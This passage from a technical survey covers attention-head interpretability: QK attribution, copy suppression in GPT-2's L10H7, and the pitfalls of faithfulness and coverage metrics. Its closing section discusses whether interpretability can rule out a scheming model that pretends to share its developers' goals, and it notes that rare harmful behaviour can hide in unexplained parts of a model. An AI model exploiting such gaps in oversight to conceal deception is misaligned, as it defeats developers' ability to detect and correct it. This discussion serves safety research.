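Suppose a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". A dictionary of attention outputs can show that information about "Sally" reached the end of the prompt. It doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of another word, because it takes their attention patterns as given. Multi-token transcoders don't explain this either, and for many prompts it is the main thing to explain.

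The breakdown of attention scores into pairs of features, which Kamath and colleagues call QK attribution, is meant to fill it. To decide which heads to examine, the researchers calculate how much each head contributes to a link between two features in neighbouring layers:

contribution of head h = a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × attention

Here a and v are a feature's strength and direction, s marks the source feature and t the target, and W_OV is the head's OV circuit. A head scores highly only if it attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The QK attributions then list the feature pairs that raised or lowered its attention score.

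For "Aunt Sally", one important pair matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature at "Sally" only where it entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

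Each list of pairs explains only one score, so researchers still have to look by hand for the features that lowered the scores at competing positions. The attributions also miss whatever the features fail to capture. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model recognised the correct answer, because much of the input from other tokens was in the reconstruction error.

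A dictionary of general rules for where a head attends would be more useful, but ordinary dictionary learning is not suited to learning one. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* explains that the method finds directions in one set of vectors, whereas attention scores come from multiplying two sets together and then pass through softmax. Jermyn and colleagues have tried using simple query-key pairs, but these have not reproduced attention patterns accurately. Lorsa may need full-size QK circuits for the same reason.

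Researchers currently combine the methods. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a system from the research group OpenMOSS that replaces attention layers with Lorsa units and MLPs with transcoders. The system also lists the feature pairs that made each Lorsa unit attend where it did. It works on Qwen3-1.7B, for which Neuronpedia hosts about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at a time.

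### One operation becomes many features

The main objection to these dictionaries is that each unit has only one output direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this is true of attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa. One direction is enough to add the information that the text is about pets, for example. But copying needs many output directions, so the dictionary has to split an induction head's one operation among many units.

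All three methods show signs of splitting induction into many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features like the one for "board", each predicting a different token by induction. In Pythia 160M, Lorsa has separate units for induction on "you", "ve", last names and abbreviations. In the multi-token transcoder, several induction features often had nearly identical head loadings, which suggests they may be fragments of the same mechanism.

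A list of narrow features can also be a worse explanation than the general rule it replaces. If a head copies whatever followed the current token last time, we can predict what the model will do with a word it has rarely seen. Hundreds of features for particular tokens don't help us predict what it will do with a token they don't cover, even if each feature is easy to interpret.

One remedy is to group features that share an attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues tried this, expecting many small groups for narrow jobs and a few large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes formed a smooth range, however many groups they asked for. There may be no natural boundary between a narrow feature and a broad operation, in which case the number of units depends partly on the researcher's choice.

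Weight decomposition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of parts allowed from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders for the MLPs kept producing more features. But each part is rank-1, so a broad operation needs several. For example, the key part that detects punctuation and other boundaries in the text works with at least 17 value parts. The researchers can group parts into larger components, but they rarely needed to in their analyses.

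### Reasons to keep studying heads

Heads are real parts of the model's computation, so researchers can remove one without changing any other weights. To remove a Lorsa unit, they must either put an imperfect replacement into the model or subtract something that the model may never compute separately. Weight decomposition avoids this problem because its parts and a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues used this property to edit how their model predicts emoticons.

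Errors in a replacement also build up from layer to layer. Kamath and colleagues considered multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs for tracing circuits, but chose SAEs on the residual stream because the other two led to larger errors overall. They still used the original heads to explain how information moved between positions. Jermyn and colleagues found attention-output features only moderately useful for tracing circuits, because the MLP features were often enough to guess them.

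Work on MLPs gives another reason for caution about replacing the original units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders against replacements that keep only an MLP's top-ranked neurons, in some versions with a learned correction. The transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than any of the neuron versions did, so a learned dictionary can be less faithful than the units it was meant to improve on. The result doesn't transfer directly to attention, because an MLP layer has thousands of neurons to choose from and an attention layer may have only 12 heads.

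Some behaviours also depend mainly on one head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* used path patching to measure how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M contributed to induction. L5H0 scored 4.00, and the next highest score was 0.89. "Induction head" is a useful label for L5H0 even though Lorsa divides the head's function among many units, and researchers can test the label by ablating the head. Smaller units may help to show whether L5H0 does anything else.

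## Measuring how much of a head or a model is explained

Researchers can test a label such as "induction head" by removing everything a head does except what the label describes, then measuring what percentage of the head's effect on the model's predictions remains. Similar scores exist for circuits and whole models. All these scores depend on what researchers compare the result with, how they measure the difference and how they average it.

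### Copy suppression in L10H7

The most complete account of a single head in a language model is probably still the 2023 study of L10H7 in GPT-2 small by McDougall and colleagues. L10H7 is one of the two negative heads in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the logits of names. On ordinary text, it does the same to almost any word that the model is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues describe this copy suppression in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and war":

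1. Earlier components predict that "love", which is already in the text, will follow "and".
2. At "and", L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love".

Lowering the logit of a wrong answer makes the right one more likely. Suppose the model would otherwise give the wrong answer, "love", a probability of 0.60 and the right answer, "war", 0.30. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.48.

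To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. All three steps were visible in 80% of the sample. The model's top ten predictions included a word from the text, that word was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head suppressed "Adobe", which made "passwords" more likely.

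The weights support the second and third steps. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.70% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. This would happen by chance about 0.02% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.24% for tokens that received more than a tenth of the head's attention.

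For the QK circuit, they built a query from the direction that predicts a single token and compared it with the key for every token. In 95.72% of cases, the highest-scoring key was the one for that same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one, which suggests that the head does not just match identical tokens, as duplicate-token heads do. That was a possibility because GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to predict them.

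### Keeping only the described mechanism

None of this shows how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues measured that by restricting the head in two ways:

- **OV restriction:** for each token the head attends to, keep only the part of its output that lowers that token's own logit.
- **QK restriction:** keep the output from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly, and replace the output from the others with averages.

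At "and" in the example, the two restrictions together preserve the suppression of "love" and little else. The score is

effect explained = 1 − D(kept mechanism) / D(head ablated)

where D is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, averaged over OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. For the denominator, the researchers replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. If the divergence is 0.100 with the head ablated and 0.0231 with only copy suppression kept, the effect explained is 1 − 0.231, or 76.9%. These two divergences are invented, but 76.9% is the figure that McDougall and colleagues reported.

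| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| OV only | 81.1% |
| QK only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of completions where ablating the head matters most | 88.1% |

Most of the missing effect comes from the OV restriction. One likely reason is that L10H7 also suppresses words related to the attended token, and the restriction removes some of this suppression. When the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the top one, the top one was a related form in 90% of cases, such as "prison" for "prisons".

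The QK restriction is fairly loose. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it keeps 50, which is plenty for a head that attends to only a few at a time.

### What the 76.9% leaves out

The restricted head still uses the original head's attention weights, so the test checks which tokens the head attends to and suppresses, but not whether the description predicts when the head will act or how strongly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain precisely when or how strongly it acts.

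They also tried a stricter test, which recalculated the attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This explained just 25% of the effect, even though they left the OV circuit unrestricted. The figure rose to 61% when they took related words into account and fitted a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which added about 100,000 numbers to the original description of three short steps.

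When this version failed badly, the head had usually attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think the test missed some copy suppression, not that the head was doing an unrelated job.

The choice of metric matters as well. With the same restrictions, the effect explained is 82% for the average change in loss but 45% for the average size of the change, ignoring its sign. L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, so gains and losses partly cancel in the first figure. An invented example with two completions shows how far apart the two can be:

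| | Change in loss, first completion | Change in loss, second completion | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head ablated | +0.50 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Only the described mechanism kept | +0.22 | −0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Effect explained | | | 90% | 47.5% |

The choice of KL divergence as the metric also favours this description. If L10H7 changes the logit of a correct but very unlikely token, this can noticeably change the loss but hardly affect the KL divergence. The QK restriction discards many such cases because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts.

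As a control, McDougall and colleagues applied the restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but many of the others scored above 50%, although most of them are not copy-suppression heads. Keeping a late head's output on the most strongly predicted tokens may preserve much of its effect, whatever its role. If a wrong description would score 50%, L10H7's 76.9% is only about 54% of the way from there to a perfect score.

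### Scoring a circuit

For a circuit, the equivalent measure is faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, also takes a baseline into account:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 and the circuit's is 0, meaning the circuit gives both answers equal logits. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's gives a faithfulness of 0%. But *MIB* ablates components by replacing their activations with those from another prompt, which may have the opposite answer. The empty circuit's logit difference could then be −3, and the same circuit would score 50%.

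Larger circuits tend to score higher on faithfulness, so *MIB* measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of its summary scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over these sizes, where 0 is best. Random circuits provide a baseline for judging this score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they scored 0.75 and the best method scored 0.02. On difficult school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, they scored 0.74 and the best method scored 0.18.

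Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used activations from other prompts instead of averages, and ablated at every position instead of only those the circuit left out. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

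Even the order of averaging made a difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the prompts and then divided. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the score was substantially higher. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5:

- Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%.
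- Dividing first gives (75% + 150%) / 2 = 112.5%.

The second method is also unstable, because a prompt on which the model has almost no preference can produce a very large percentage. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be good even when the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

The replacement values partly determine what the circuit has to do. Zeros remove any general signal that a name should come next, while averages over similar sentences preserve it, so a circuit tested with averages only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues argue that neither choice of values is simply correct, and that researchers should decide which of the two tasks they want to explain.

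The circuit with the higher faithfulness score isn't always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size that automatic methods had found for four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

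### How a small loss can hide a large gap

Loss recovered, the usual score for SAEs, has the same form as effect explained, with zero ablation as its baseline. Every other replacement therefore scores higher when the model performs worse with zeros. If zeroing a layer's output raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, an SAE that raises it to 3.1 recovers 80%. If the baseline is instead the layer's average output, which raises the loss only to 3.25, the same SAE recovers 60%.

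The problem is greatest when the SAE replaces the whole residual stream, since setting that to zero destroys everything the model has computed so far. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

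These figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.24. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 12, an SAE that leaves the loss at 2.24 recovers 97.6% of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar measure when they converted the loss of their decomposed model into a share of its training.

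Researchers still use the zero baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, measures loss recovered relative to a residual stream set to zero. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features as a necessary but not sufficient test.

Loss recovered also doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the features. To measure understanding as well, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* described features in GPT-2 small with simple token patterns, predicted each feature's activity from its description, and rebuilt the residual stream from the predictions. The descriptions explained more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens alone could. This score falls if either the features or their descriptions are poor, so it comes closer to measuring how much researchers understand.

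### Causal scrubbing

Circuit faithfulness tests whether a circuit includes the right components, but not what each one computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both by working out which activations could be swapped without changing the model's behaviour if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. When the model reads (5, 6, 7), researchers can test this as follows:

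- Replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
- Do not take B's activation from that input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- Replace C's activation with its value on any input at all.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing replacements at random from those the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

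The same approach can test a head's role. If a head only copies the previous token, replacing its output with its output from an unrelated text that has the same previous token should not make the model worse. If it does, the head must be using something else from the text.

The result can also be expressed as loss recovered, but with a different baseline:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

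L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are compared with the correct answers to other inputs. A hypothesis that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs scores 0%.

This baseline can also inflate a score, because a confident model has a very high loss when its outputs are matched with the wrong answers. Suppose a model that answers yes-or-no questions has a normal loss of 0.2, a scrubbed loss of 0.5 and a shuffled loss of 3.2. The hypothesis then recovers 90% of the loss. But assigning 50% to each answer gives a loss of 0.69, and with that as the baseline, the hypothesis recovers 39%.

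A vague hypothesis can also score well, because it allows few swaps. One that treats the whole model as a single unexplained block allows none, so it scores 100%. Redwood Research therefore suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and checking how the score changes as the claims become more specific. Even a specific hypothesis can score well and still be wrong, since the method checks only whether the swapped inputs are interchangeable.

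### Combining heads into a figure for the model

To estimate how much of a model is explained, researchers could take a weighted average of the effect explained for each head:

coverage = Σ (weight × effect explained) / Σ weight

Heads without a description count as 0% explained. Suppose a model has ten heads and researchers can describe only one. The description explains 77% of that head's effect, and that head accounts for half of the total effect when they ablate the heads one at a time.

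| What the researchers count | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Heads with a description | 10% |
| Heads, adjusted for effect explained | 7.7% |
| Ablation effect of heads with a description | 50% |
| Ablation effect, adjusted for effect explained | 38.5% |

The researchers' knowledge is the same in every row. By head count, the description of L10H7 covers 0.769 of one head out of 144, or about 0.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small. The surveys of every head in a model cannot fill in the rest, because they did not measure how much of a head's effect each label explains.

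Weighting heads by their effect seems more informative, since describing heads that barely matter then counts for little. But the score depends on which effects researchers include. McDougall and colleagues found that nearly all the heads in the first nine layers of GPT-2 small had small direct effects on the output, while most heads in layer 10 had larger ones. If heads were weighted by direct effect, explaining a previous-token head in an early layer would therefore count for almost nothing, even if the model's induction heads depended on it.

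### Why the effects of heads don't add up

The weighted average also assumes that each head has its own share of a fixed total. This fails when heads depend on one another. In the next table, two heads together account for a behaviour worth 1.0:

| | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Sum | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head can do most of the job | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
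| The job needs both heads | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The sum is too small in the first case and too large in the second. The joint effect minus the sum is called the interaction, and it is 0.8 in the first case and −1.0 in the second. Gong and colleagues show that the effect of removing any group of heads is exactly the sum of their separate effects and all the interactions among them. Ten heads can have 1,013 interactions, so measuring each one quickly becomes impractical as the group grows.

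Self-repair produces the first pattern, so a coverage figure based on ablating the name movers alone would give researchers little credit for explaining them.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the effect of patching a single component includes interactions, because it depends on what the other components are doing. In the indirect-object circuit, this made some components look unimportant and others look more important than they are. The paper also shows that changing the estimator or the size of the unit can fail in other ways.

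A better test restricts all the described heads to their described mechanisms at once, then compares the damage with the damage from ablating them all. It applies the formula for effect explained to the whole group, so it includes interactions between the heads and shows whether small errors in the descriptions build up. Later components can still compensate for the damage, so the result also depends on the rest of the model.

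### What a coverage claim must state

Readers need five pieces of information to interpret a percentage for a head, a circuit or a model. The last column gives them for the 76.9% figure.

| Item | What to state | For L10H7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the percentage is a share of, and which parts of the original computation the test keeps | One head's direct effect on the logits, using the head's own attention weights |
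| Text distribution | The texts or prompts used | OpenWebText |
| Baseline | What counts as 0% | The head's direct effect replaced with its average |
| Metric | How the researchers measured the remaining difference | KL divergence from the full model's predictions |
| Weighting | How they combined texts, heads or tasks | Divergences averaged before division, so completions where the head has a large effect count most |

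## How role labels and coverage figures mislead

A researcher can state all five of these correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The task may be unusually simple, the label may hold only for the prompts in the experiment, or many other circuits may score just as well. All three problems have appeared in published work, and researchers have tests that can expose them. Telling whether the unexplained part of a model contains something dangerous is much harder.

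### Tasks chosen for their clean answers

Circuit studies need tasks with a short answer that a script can check. Geng and colleagues, for example, compared faithfulness scores on four tasks that already had published circuits: completing a name, the end of a year, a Python docstring and an acronym. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss the habit of choosing such tasks as "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

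Many of these tasks put the answer in the prompt, so a model can succeed by finding the right token and copying it. Researchers who study such tasks will naturally find heads that match, copy and suppress tokens. Those heads exist, but their prominence among the named roles is weak evidence of how much of a model's computation they perform. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, induction and copying received only a small share of the model's attention.

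Researchers also choose which inputs to test within a task when they write its templates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. An average over templates on which the circuit works would not reveal these failures.

Researchers can check for selection by starting from the head instead of the task, as Luger and colleagues did with the answer-selection head. They can then count how many of the passages where the head writes most fit its label. For a circuit, they can define the task before they begin, include awkward inputs, and report a separate score for each kind of input.

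Most of the studies that criticise role labels also use simple tasks, such as adding clock times or copying a sequence of words. They show that a well-supported label can fail, but not how often labels fail on ordinary text.

### Labels that do not carry over to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that a head performs a computation. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to add and subtract clock times. Quirke selected the five heads whose removal reduced performance on these prompts the most, relative to other prompts, and L0H0 ranked first.

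| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the output of the five heads to zero | The correct answer's log-probability fell by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the heads' outputs | It identified the kind of problem 77% to 91% of the time across Qwen's selected sets of heads |
| Same-prompt repair | Remove L0H0, then restore its normal output at the prompt's positions | This repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% for the answer's positions |
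| Cross-prompt transfer | Move L0H0's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt | The addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 in log-probability |

L0H0 appears to pass all four tests. An increase of 1.209 makes the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as probable, as we would expect if the head made the model add.

The control rules this out. Quirke also moved L0H0's output between prompts that asked for the same computation and differed only in surface form. If the head carried the operation, this should have had less effect, because the operation did not change. Instead, the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, or about 3.8 times. Wrong answers in the right format also rose. Quirke concludes that the head carries general information about the prompt, which is plausible because a head in the first layer receives only the token embeddings.

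Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads whose output at the prompt's positions repaired at least 82% of the damage. None passed the transfer test. In three cases the controls moved the answer about as much as the transfer did, and in the other five the transfer had almost no effect or pushed the answer the wrong way.

The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of problem. Each kind had 25 prompts with fixed templates, and many of the transfer results have no confidence intervals. It is also unclear whether the test would detect a portable operation if a head carried one. A known function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method could switch the operation in only one of three small models that Quirke trained to add and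 subtract, and the other two had not formed a compact signal to switch. The results therefore show that the first three kinds of evidence do not guarantee the fourth, but they do not rule out that some heads carry an operation.

Many labels don't need to pass this test. A previous-token head, for example, has its role whether or not its output means anything in another prompt. The test matters for labels such as "addition head", which imply that the head determines what the model computes. If such a head fails the test, the finding that the model needs it still stands, but its label should be narrower. Quirke found that L23H12 in Qwen, whose removal did the most damage to arithmetic, was needed mainly while the model was writing the answer. In further tests, removing it also damaged outputs unrelated to arithmetic.

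### Labels that change sign between tasks

Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found heads that respond to the examples in a prompt but lower the correct answer's score. A label such as "function-vector head" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the head helps with the task.

The prompts gave four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. In one task the rules were comparisons, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7. In the other they concerned divisibility. Wang measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, which we can call R, on pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. A head's score is

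d = (R with the head's contribution restored − R under the changed rule) / (R under the original rule − R under the changed rule)

Suppose R is 1.0 under the original rule and −1.0 under the changed one. If restoring one head's direct contribution moves R from −1.0 to −0.8, the head scores 0.10. If R moves to −1.2, the head scores −0.10. Wang calls heads that score at least 0.05 writers and those that score −0.05 or less cancellers. Across two tasks and three Pythia models, Wang assigned the writer label 54 times and the canceller label 27 times.

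Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts. The table shows the average change in R for two of the six combinations of model and task.

| Heads removed | Pythia 410M, comparison rules | Pythia 1B, divisibility rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | −0.25 | −0.99 |
| Cancellers | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Both | 0.00 | −0.78 |

Anyone who removed all 14 heads in the first column together would conclude that they did nothing. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, can favor different roles on different rules. On the comparison rules, Wang's top 20 heads by this measure included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

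The cancellers' role also depended on the task. In Pythia 410M, the heads that acted as cancellers on the comparison task helped the model produce antonyms, and removing them lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. On capital cities, they again worked against the correct answer. L11H4, a canceller on both rule tasks, helped slightly with antonyms and had almost no effect on capitals.

The evidence that cancellers make the model less accurate is weaker. Setting their outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations, but the models chose the right label only 55% to 61% of the time without this change. When Wang replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros on the divisibility rules, removing the writers raised accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 points, more than removing the cancellers did. Which group "helps" therefore depends on whether we look at accuracy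 or the average of R. It's also unclear how many of these heads are function-vector heads in the original sense, because Wang selected them by their direct contribution to the answer, whereas Todd and colleagues had used a causal test.

Researchers can catch a change in the sign of a head's effect by reporting signed effects, removing groups of heads with opposing effects separately, and repeating the measurement on a second task. The head's role label should then name the task, as in "lowers the correct label's score on comparison rules".

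### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether two circuits for the same task work differently when they share few connections. They gave models five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the models had to produce the target. This is a pure induction task, so it stays the same whichever words the researchers use. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set that followed natural frequencies.

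The circuits came from ACDC, a method that goes through a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output. Three runs for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words produced 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised because, in the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more connections, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The researchers measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit, so two circuits of 100 connections each that share 56 have an overlap of 56/144, or 0.39.

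To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five sets of words. They then added the connections found for only one set and tested the result on every set.

| Measurement in Pythia 1.4B | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits from the same band | 0.385 |
| Overlap between circuits from different bands | 0.366 |
| Gain in accuracy from one band's own connections, on that band | 75.6 points |
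| Gain from the same connections, on the other bands | 73.3 points |

Connections labelled "for rare words" helped almost as much with common words. Across the five models, the gain on other word-frequency bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits were equally accurate. The model probably has several routes for the same information, and small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

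A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect a difference when there is one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

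Their conclusion covers only differences in word frequency. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement with similar results, but all the larger models were from the Pythia family. They also kept or removed each connection at every position in the text at once, so they could have missed a difference in where the model uses it.

### How lenient scoring hides missing connections

The same experiments show how much a circuit's score depends on which parts of the model researchers leave intact. Suppose a head sends its output to 200 later components, and the circuit includes three of those connections. Edge-level scoring keeps only those three, while source-level scoring keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit.

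Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the shared core at both edge level and source level. The more lenient source-level scoring raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia 70M and by 85 points in Pythia 1.4B, where a core that got about 12% of answers right by itself appeared to get about 97% right. This core was deliberately incomplete. ACDC's full circuits were already fairly accurate at edge level, so source-level scoring could not have raised their scores as much.

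Source-level scoring is reasonable if the claim is only that a certain set of heads is enough for the task. It is misleading when researchers use the score to support a diagram of which head feeds which. Comparing that score with one that allows only the connections in the diagram shows how much of the performance depends on connections the diagram leaves out.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on every condition before claiming that two mechanisms differ.

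The reverse mistake is to treat one circuit as one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing methods to data that mixed two tasks the model handles differently. The methods returned a single circuit that combined both tasks, and this circuit could still be faithful. The paper proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them, then searching for a circuit in each group.

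Choosing the circuit with the highest score doesn't solve these problems. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to the replacement values. Geng and colleagues found evidence of this using pairs of equal-sized circuits made by editing published ones. On a year-completion task, the circuit that matched the model's answers less well scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

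Researchers then took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had persistently ranked in the wrong order, and restored some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the pairs. However, they judged which circuit was better by running both with replacement signals from other prompts, so their standard of comparison also involved an altered model. A practical check is to repeat the ranking with several kinds of replacement and distrust any ranking that changes.

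### What the unexplained part could hide

Some researchers hope to inspect a model's internals and rule out scheming, where the model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For this purpose, the unexplained part of the model matters more than the explained part.

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris raised this objection with Neel Nanda in a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* They doubted that even induction heads were well explained. They estimated that replacing those heads with code that performs strict induction would recover only 10% to 20% of the performance the model loses when the heads' outputs are replaced with averages.

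They also argued that an explanation with a high percentage could leave out everything that makes a capable model different from a weaker one, because a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. By their rough estimate, GPT-3.5 had already achieved about 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word statistics. An explanation that recovered 90% of that improvement might therefore contain nothing specific to GPT-4. Greenblatt suggested that explanations of large models would need to reach about 99%.

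Even a description that explains 99% of a head's effect might miss a rare behaviour. Suppose ablating a head changes the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.1. On one token in a million, the head also does something harmful that changes the prediction by 5. That adds only 0.000005 to the average, so a description that left it out could still explain 99.995% of the head's effect. Average coverage on ordinary text measures how well researchers understand common behaviour, and scheming might be rare.

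The sceptics added that a complete explanation might not settle the question either, since parts that each make sense could still interact in unforeseen ways. They thought such evidence was unlikely to lower the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, which would take someone who began with a 20% probability of scheming to about 2.4%.

Nanda replied that an explanation can be useful without covering everything, and that the important differences between two models may lie in a few places that researchers could study directly. He also pointed out that any ablation disturbs a model, so some of the missing performance may come from the test rather than an undiscovered algorithm. But he agreed that listing all of a model's features to rule out deception would require something like 99.9% coverage.

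Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. By 2025, Nanda had moved closer to the sceptics. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he wrote that he had once seen interpretability as a path to highly reliable safeguards but no longer did. He argued that researchers can find evidence of deception but can hardly prove that they have not missed any. He thought that methods based only on a model's inputs and outputs had equally serious problems, and recommended using them alongside interpretability.

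To get around the problem, one commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Someone objected in reply that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts it described. McDougall and colleagues reported a higher figure for L10H7, 76.9%, but they explained only 25% on a stricter test that is closer to using a working replacement for the head. Nanda also doubted that a reconstruction made of SAE features would contain only what people understood, because the exact strengths of the features could carry other information.

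### Judging partial understanding by its uses

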